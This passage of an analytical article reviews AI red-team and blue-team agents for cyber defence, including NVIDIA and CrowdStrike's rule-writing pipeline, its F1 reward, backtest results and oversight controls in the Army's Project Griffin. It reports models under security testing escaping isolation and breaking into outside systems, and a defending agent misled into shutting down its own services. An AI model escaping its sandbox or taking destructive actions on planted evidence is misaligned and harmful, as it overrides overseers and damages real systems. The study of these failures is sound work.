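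A replay is a better test, but it only checks for missed attacks. A rule that matched every event in the logs would pass. NVIDIA lists six mechanisms in the defensive harness, and none of them runs a draft rule against harmless traffic before deployment. The independent review therefore has to stop rules that are too broad, and it depends on a model's assessment.

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one model drafts a Sigma rule and a second scores it and returns feedback until the rule is good enough. Kinds of mistakes that the judging model can't detect can survive every revision. NVIDIA and CrowdStrike gave their judge a fresh context, which should at least stop it from inheriting the blue agent's assumptions. NVIDIA doesn't report how often the judge agreed with human experts.

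Another option is to write the rules without language models. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) uses fixed templates to turn the findings of simulated attacks into rules. Each rule links to the finding that produced it, so a reviewer can check what the rule is supposed to catch. But the rules can detect only what the templates cover.

### What the rule-writing model learned from

The blue agent used two of NVIDIA's open models. Nemotron 3 Ultra reconstructed the attack, planned the work and called the tools. A specialised version of Nemotron 3 Super wrote and repaired the rules when Ultra passed it the job.

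CrowdStrike trained the specialist in three stages. It first continued the model's general training with cybersecurity material, then fine-tuned it on 9,349 examples of writing rules and repairing them over several steps. The examples covered 59 types of program-generated error, and some included real error messages from LogScale, CrowdStrike's log search system.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a query, and LogScale tried to run it. If the query was invalid, the model received the error message and had up to five attempts to repair it. A query that still didn't run got no reward. If the query ran, a program compared the events it returned with those a reference query returned from the same logs.

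The reward was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the returned events that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct events that the query returned. An event is correct if the reference query returned it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 events and the reference query returns 10 of them:

| Query | Events returned | Correct events among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
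|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasonable | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Far too broad | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Far too narrow | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A simple average of precision and recall would give the overly broad query 0.505, even though 990 of its 1,000 results are wrong. F1 stays much closer to the lower of the two, so the model can't get a high reward by returning everything.

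The reward takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it treats the reference query as perfect. Suppose the reference misses five malicious events, and the model writes a query that returns those five as well as the original ten. Precision falls to 10/15 and F1 to 0.8, so the model gets a lower reward even though its rule is better.

The logs were also synthetic. Two queries that return the same events from these logs earn the same reward, even if one would raise thousands of false alarms on a working network.

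As NVIDIA describes the training, the red agent improved the defender's rules but not its weights. Its attacks gave the blue agent evidence to write rules from and tests for the finished rules, but they had no part in this reward. The reward taught the specialist to write queries that run and return the requested events, which is close to translation, while Nemotron 3 Ultra still had to decide what to look for. CrowdStrike had earlier built a model to translate plain-language requests into the company's query language, using queries written by its own security staff.

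Researchers can also compute F1 from real attack telemetry. For *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) attacked Linux machines, container clusters and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and kept one to three days of telemetry from each log source, including harmless background activity. An agent reads public threat reports, explores the logs and writes a rule. A program then checks each log entry the rule returns against patterns that identify the attack. Rule quality makes up 65% of the total score, and the rest comes from sensible intermediate steps, such as choosing the right logs.

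The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. The 16 averaged 0.585 on Linux tasks but 0.282 on cloud tasks, where the attacks had several steps and left evidence in different logs. These results date from March 2026, so newer models may do better. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using their score as a training reward. This would be similar to CrowdStrike's training, but with real attacks instead of synthetic logs.

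### Backtests and live tests

The researchers backtest a rule by running it against the recorded attack it was written from. With Nemotron 3 Ultra and a default harness, 16.5% of the generated rules caught that attack, averaged over eight sessions. With the tuned harness and the specialised rule writer, the average rose to 41.9% over six sessions.

NVIDIA changed the model and the harness together, and it acknowledges that the improvement comes from the whole pipeline. Some of the improvement is expected, because the tuned harness replays each draft rule against the captured telemetry and sends back any that find nothing. Rules checked this way should do better in a backtest on the same attack.

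Better instructions can also improve a model's performance without any training. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini notes written by experts, its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432. Changing only the harness in one experiment and only the rule writer in another would show how much each contributed to NVIDIA's result.

The percentages are based on the number of rules, not the number of attack steps. A pipeline that wrote one rule for one step could score 100% and leave the rest of the attack undetected.

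In a harder live test, NVIDIA and CrowdStrike deployed every rule that had passed the backtest, unchanged, and ran eight new attacks from the same scenario family. They did the same with rules from a system built on a frontier model. A third-party model judged whether each alert matched the intended attack behaviour.

| Result | Nemotron pipeline | Frontier-model system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules that passed the backtest | 11 | 35 |
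| Rules that caught at least one new attack | 5 (45%) | 10 (29%) |
| Those that also stayed quiet on harmless test traffic | 4 | 9 |
| New attacks caught by these quiet rules | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Rules that passed every quality check | 3 | 0 |

Across both systems, 46 rules caught the recorded attack, but 31 of them caught none of the eight new ones, although all eight came from the same scenario family. A backtest is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule will catch new attacks.

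Some of those 31 rules were probably fitted too closely to the recording. Others may be good rules for steps that the red agent didn't repeat. NVIDIA doesn't separate the two kinds, but the difference matters to a security team, which should delete the first and may want to keep the second.

The test is too small to rank the systems. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least as large as the one observed (5 out of 11 against 10 out of 35) would occur about 46% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. NVIDIA also reports an average of 2.6 detections per rule for its own pipeline and 1.1 for the other system, but doesn't say whether the average includes rules that never fired.

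The difference in the last row of the table is harder to attribute to chance. By the same test, a result as uneven as three rules against none would occur only about 1% of the time if the rules were independent. They probably aren't, since rules written in one session about one attack are likely to be similar.

The quality checks also suited the Nemotron pipeline. To pass them all, a rule had to describe behaviour, combine several signals and avoid environment-specific strings, and the pipeline's harness had already checked its rules for all three. NVIDIA doesn't name the frontier model or describe its harness. If that harness lacked the same checks, the result is evidence that the checks work, but not that Nemotron writes better rules than a frontier model.

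A company choosing between the two sets of rules would care most about how many attacks each one catches, and the two differed by a single attack. Together, the three rules that passed every check caught all eight attacks, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 63%, even for attacks of this type. A rule also had to catch at least one of these eight attacks to qualify, so testing the rules on new attacks would give a fairer estimate.

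NVIDIA reports several other limits. The test covered one scenario family and included too little harmless traffic to estimate how many false alarms the rules would raise in real use. The harness failed in three of the eight live attacks, but the telemetry was complete and the researchers kept those runs. NVIDIA fairly describes the result as a directional case study, not a general benchmark.

Amazon had already built a similar loop, Autonomous Threat Analysis, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on in November. Amazon's red agents run real commands on isolated test machines, and its blue agents check rules against the resulting logs. In one case, the system generated 64 variants of a common way to control a compromised machine remotely and wrote an improved rule. The rule scored 1.00 for both precision and recall on those variants and an hour of production data.

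That is closer to a backtest than to NVIDIA's live test, because the same system produced the variants and the rule. An hour is also too short to show much about false alarms, since a rule that averaged one a day would have about a 96% chance of raising none in a given hour. Amazon's claim that the whole process takes about four hours instead of weeks is more persuasive. A person still has to approve each change before it goes into production.

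### No results from repeated rounds

The main promise of a closed loop is that the defence improves with each round. NVIDIA hasn't published any measurement of this. Its results cover one round, in which rules written from a recorded attack were tested on eight new attacks.

To show improvement, the researchers could report the share of attacks that went undetected after each round. They would also need to rerun the earlier attacks, since a later revision might weaken a rule that used to work. Adding rules can also produce more false alarms, so they should report the number of false alarms alongside the detection rate.

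NVIDIA describes a loop in which a red agent uses information about the new rules to try to evade them, but doesn't report whether this happened in the eight live attacks. If not, the results show how well the rules handle natural variation between attacks, but not how well they work against an attacker that adapts to them. The evidence for co-trained defenders in simulated networks has the same gap, although evasion would be simpler to test with NVIDIA's rules because they stay fixed while the attacker searches for a way past them.

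### What CrowdStrike claims for SafeMind

CrowdStrike sells the approach as SafeMind, launched on 1 September 2026. SafeMind consists of an offensive model called Red Tempest, a defensive model called Blue Solano and the harnesses that run them. CrowdStrike (2026) claims that, compared with leading frontier models and open-source baselines, SafeMind has a 29% higher detection rate, repairs problems six times faster and costs 99% less for detection and remediation.

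These are CrowdStrike's own figures, and the announcement doesn't name the other models, describe the attacks or give the number of tests. It's also unclear whether "29% higher" means a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the other models detected half of the attacks, SafeMind detected 64.5% under the first reading and 79% under the second.

The cost figures for Blue Solano also vary. In its technical account, NVIDIA repeats a CrowdStrike claim that the model is 13% more accurate than the leading proprietary model tested, at 97% lower cost. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA (2026) puts the saving at 99%. Work that costs $100 with the proprietary model would cost $3 by the first figure and $1 by the second. CrowdStrike may have run more than one comparison, but NVIDIA doesn't explain the discrepancy in either document.

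The live test doesn't confirm any of these claims, and its published results don't include costs or repair times. CrowdStrike based both Blue Solano and the test's rule writer on Nemotron 3 Super, but NVIDIA's technical account doesn't identify the rule writer as Blue Solano or name the model behind the red agent. NVIDIA also isn't a neutral evaluator, because it is CrowdStrike's design partner and SafeMind is built on NVIDIA's models.

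CrowdStrike also says that SafeMind's harnesses continually set the two models against each other to improve them. This could mean that Red Tempest's attacks change Blue Solano's weights, or only that they lead to better rules and repairs. The published experiment offers evidence of better rules and repairs from a single round, but none of changed weights.

CrowdStrike describes a higher standard for evaluations in *Benchmaxxing*. The company says it keeps the people who write its evaluations apart from those who build the systems, and runs tests often enough to report the full distribution of errors. Its launch claims for SafeMind include no such distribution. The launch announcement also gives no SafeMind score on CyberSOCEval, a public benchmark that CrowdStrike developed with Meta.

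Customers have so far received more of the attacking side than the defending side. The first commercial service uses Red Tempest to review code for flaws, and CrowdStrike describes both models as components of future products. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in November the company opened early access to a service much closer to the full loop. Red Tempest looks for ways to reach a customer's most important systems, CrowdStrike generates patches, configuration changes or new detection rules, and Red Tempest attacks again to test them. A repair that stops Red Tempest may not stop a different attacker, a limitation shared by Frydman and colleagues' before-and-after tests.

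There is still no outside evidence on SafeMind. Chakraborty and colleagues tested only general-purpose models, months before SafeMind launched. *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con* (Villamil, 2026) reports analysts' reactions to the keynote, but no tests. SE Labs, an independent laboratory, evaluated CrowdStrike's Falcon product against ransomware, but it completed its *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026) in January, almost eight months before the launch.

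## From the training range to a working network

Real networks gain and lose machines all the time, but a defender that does well on one simulated network may not even run on another. In CAGE 2, the defender's neural network takes in four bits for each of 13 hosts and chooses among 145 actions. With a fourteenth host, it would need 56 bits of input and 156 actions, so someone would have to resize and retrain it.

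### One defender for segments of different sizes

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes a defender for CAGE 4 that avoids this problem. A graph neural network, which processes hosts and the links between them, condenses the alerts into 70 numbers however many hosts there are. PPO then chooses among only five actions. It can do nothing, check the least compromised host for malware, or act on the most compromised host by removing the intruder, restoring the host or placing a decoy on it. A separate program identifies the least or most compromised host. It treats a host with both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection as the most compromised, and if several hosts tie, it takes the first.

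Four of CAGE 4's five segments consist of one subnet with up to 16 hosts, and the fifth has three subnets with up to 48 hosts in total. Dudman and Bull trained a separate agent for each segment, then trained a single agent and put a copy of it in all five. Each arrangement played 100 games of 500 steps:

| Defender | Average score | Improvement on doing nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | −6,650 | 0% |
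| Acts at random | −5,150 | 23% |
| Ordinary PPO, five agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| New method, five agents | −2,773 | 58% |
| New method, one agent copied five times | −2,048 | 69% |

The single agent's lead over ordinary PPO is more than six times its standard error, so luck in individual games doesn't explain it. But Dudman and Bull don't report repeated training runs, so the lead could still come from luck in training. The single agent also learned from all five segments at once, which gave it more varied experience. Both versions of the new method acted in 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO.

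The agent trained on the same five segments it defended in the test. The result therefore shows that one set of weights can handle both 16 hosts and 48, but not that it can handle a network it wasn't trained on. Training on the four small segments and testing on the large one would have been a better check of that. The agent also loses more than ten times as many points as the leading CAGE 4 entries, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Dudman and Bull point out that the best entries used hand-written rules or kept track of earlier observations.

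A new network may also have different sensors. This agent expects two yes-or-no signals from every host, so someone would have to translate a company's real alerts into that form. Dudman and Bull recommend trying the agent next on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, where it would only advise people.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a detection rule wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless events. On a network that logs 10 million harmless events a day, it raises

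10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000

false alarms a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss each one, that is 167 hours of work, or 21 eight-hour shifts. If an intruder also causes five malicious events that day and the rule catches them all, only 5 of the 1,005 alarms are real, or about 0.5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the rule could flag no more than 1 in 2 million harmless events.

This problem is easy to miss on a range because the simulated users do so little. In a test with 5,000 harmless events, the same rule has about a 61% chance of raising no false alarms. NVIDIA's live test of generated rules had too little harmless traffic to estimate a false-alarm rate. CAGE 4 does include false alarms, but at a rate its designers chose.

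Testers can work out how much harmless traffic they need to test a rule. If the rule raises no false alarms in n independent harmless events, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that it will average less than one false alarm a day on this network, they would need about 30 million harmless events with no false alarms. The network logs that many events in three days, so a company can run the test more easily than a laboratory can.

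Three quiet days still don't rule out every problem. Harmless events come in bursts, and a backup that runs once a quarter could set off thousands of alarms in one night. The recorded logs may also contain an unnoticed intrusion, in which case a correct alarm would look like a false one.

Too many alarms also help the attacker. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) that the most common failure is acting too slowly on a correct alert. He says this often happens because a company has switched on every available alert and its analysts can't keep up.

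A blue agent could investigate the alarms before a person sees them. If it dismissed 99% of the 1,000 false alarms and kept all five real ones, analysts would have 15 alarms to check instead of 1,005, and a third of them would be real. But if the agent isolated a machine for each of the 15, it would cut off about ten healthy machines a day.

### How much a defender may do on its own

An attacker can cause an outage by tricking the defender into blocking a legitimate system. For example, someone could take a hospital's booking system offline without breaking it, by planting false evidence that leads the defender to isolate it. Similarly, the Claude team in the student competition shut down its own services, apparently because the red team sent it a misleading message.

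How sure a defender should be before it acts depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a wrong block and D the damage that a correct block prevents. Blocking pays off on average if

pD > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + D)

Suppose correctly isolating a machine prevents $20,000 of damage. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, the defender should isolate it once the probability that the alarm is real exceeds about 1%. If wrongly isolating a payroll server costs $20,000, that probability has to exceed 50%. An alarm with a one-in-three chance of being real would justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

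The US Army asked for this kind of graded response in August 2026, when it invited companies to propose defensive agents for a pilot called Project Griffin. According to IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the system must distinguish real threats from false positives, isolate hosts or block traffic through existing security tools, and keep an audit trail by creating or updating a service ticket for every action.

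DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that administrators must also be able to set the confidence thresholds for different levels of response, stop pending higher-level actions within seconds with a "master kill switch," and reverse the agents' commands with an "undo" function. The agents could take seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

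These controls limit the damage from a mistake, but someone has to notice it first. Undoing a block reconnects the server but doesn't make up for the hours of lost service, and the kill switch stops only pending actions. Attackers can also target the agents themselves. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told a conference audience that vulnerable agents would leave the network more exposed than before. The contests run by Balassone and colleagues support this concern, since the attacker often took over the defender's management software.

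According to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026), the Army received more than 100 submissions and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot. For now the Army wants the agents to respond with a human operator, but it may let them act alone later. The published requirements don't specify how suppliers should train the agents, so a product could qualify without having trained against a red agent.

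Keeping people in charge has a drawback too, because it slows the response. Hutchins cites CrowdStrike's estimate that in 2025 an intruder took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another one or to gain higher privileges. If approval and repair take 30 minutes, the average intruder will already have done so, even if the defender recognises the attack instantly. He therefore recommends isolating machines automatically for alerts that ordinary work almost never triggers, such as those for credential theft. Unlike a ransomware attack, isolation is reversible, since the company can reconnect the machine. Most endpoint tools can already isolate machines automatically without a language model.

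Attackers don't need anyone's approval to use AI, and criminals can tolerate mistakes that a hospital can't. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

### The argument for building red agents

Training a blue agent against a capable attacker means that someone has to build the attacker. In their February 2026 position paper, Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should do so:

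1. AI agents make attacks so cheap that criminals can target systems that were never worth a skilled person's time.
2. Developers try to prevent misuse by filtering training data, training models to refuse and restricting access. None of this stops an attacker who runs an open-weight model and retrains it.
3. Defenders should therefore expect capable attacking agents, and need to predict what they will do.
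4. To make those predictions, defenders should build such agents themselves, under strict controls.

The paper proposes three controls. Developers would test the offensive ability of each version of an agent and use the result to decide where it may run. They would confine the agent to isolated ranges, with tamper-evident logs of every tool call. They would then use the agent's findings to train purely defensive agents, and release only those.

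The first three steps are persuasive, but the fourth needs more support. Defenders can already learn a lot by running existing models against their own networks, so a new and stronger attacker is worth the added risk only if it reveals weaknesses that existing models miss. The paper doesn't measure how often that would happen.

Zhuo and colleagues criticize access restrictions because even restricted models can leak or be copied by outsiders, yet their own plan depends on restricting the attacking agent. They concede that keeping such agents out of criminals' hands would be even harder than building them, and suggest controlling access through the surrounding computer systems instead of relying on the model to refuse. That should help, but it doesn't remove the risk of a leak.

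The training records also need protection. Normann and colleagues nearly doubled a small model's success rate just by training it to imitate a larger model's successful attacks. Logs that help a blue agent recognise attacks could therefore help someone else train an attacker, even if the original red agent never left the range. A defensive agent can also be harmful, because one that can explain the cause of a flaw well enough to repair it has found much of what an attacker needs.

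Criminals are already misusing software built for red teams. In November 2026 the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with such tools (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency added that the tools gave attackers no new capability and exploited no new kinds of weakness. The misuse has, however, made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which puts organisations with poor defences at risk.

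A red agent can also get out of its test environment on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, and that most of the models involved in these cases used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are a serious problem for the position paper, because its plan depends on isolating attackers stronger than today's.

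The risk varies a lot between training methods. The CAGE attackers choose from abstract actions that exist only in the simulator, so a stolen copy would be useless against a real company. A language model that writes working commands gives a defender more realistic practice but is much more dangerous, so developers can't get the most useful opponents without taking on most of the risk.

### Do attacks really move at "machine speed"?

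Hutchins rejects the claims, often made by security companies, that attackers now move at machine speed and that only AI can stop them. He points out that automated attacks are decades old, and that in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Language models are slower than ordinary code. Most criminals also have little reason to build AI tools when they can buy attack services that already work.

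Attackers still tend to work by hand after the break-in, looking for credentials and moving between machines. This stage has been getting faster, but the trend began before ChatGPT, and Hutchins sees little evidence that AI is behind it. He also cites AISI's earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model took over a deliberately weak network with no defenders in only 3 of 10 attempts. He estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human attackers.

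He advises companies to harden the network first. They should protect stored credentials, give every machine a different administrator password, stop ordinary machines from connecting to each other and limit what each account can do. If a stolen password opens nothing else, the speed of the response matters much less. He considers AI defenders unproven against AI attackers, and fears that executives will buy them instead of doing this work.

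Part of this argument is now out of date. The expected rise in attacks had not appeared when Hutchins wrote, but by late November the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Two newer models have also beaten AISI's much better protected Zero Energy network in every completed run, typically for a few hundred dollars. That test doesn't show what criminals can do with the public versions, which have safeguards, but the 3-in-10 success rate and the high cost are no longer good reasons to dismiss AI attackers.

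His advice about priorities is better supported. The NCSC also says that established security practice remains valid and that AI mainly harms organisations that neglect the basics. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that one of the two models that beat AISI's network could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible because AISI's network had strong controls but lacked recent patches.

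The best reply to Hutchins is that red agents can help with the hardening he recommends. He tells companies to assume that an intruder will get in, give a red team a workstation or an employee's credentials, and practise stopping the team from reaching its goal. A red agent could repeat that exercise after every major change to the network, which few companies could afford with a human team. The resulting repairs would also slow human attackers, so the exercise is worthwhile even if AI attacks remain rare.

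Hutchins also warns that some human red teams try to win by any means, which leaves their clients prepared for unlikely attacks while real ones still succeed. This warning applies to trained attackers in particular, because reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for winning, whether or not a real criminal would attack that way. A defender trained against such an attacker may learn to stop strategies that only work on the range.

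### What a field trial would need to measure

Amazon has come closer to a field result than NVIDIA or Dreadnode, because it tested a generated rule on an hour of production data. None of the three companies has published how many real intrusions its defender caught or missed, how long containment took, or how much wrong blocks disrupted service. The Army's pilot could eventually supply these figures, but Harper's October account includes no performance results.

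Detection would take a long time to measure. If a company suffers two serious intrusions in a year and the blue agent catches both, the result is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16%. The company also can't count the intrusions that nobody found. Pooling results from many companies would give a larger sample, and unannounced red-team exercises would provide attacks whose timing and route the testers know.

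False alarms and wrong blocks would show up much sooner. A company could run the agent for a few weeks with permission only to recommend actions, and have its staff record which ones they would have had to reverse.
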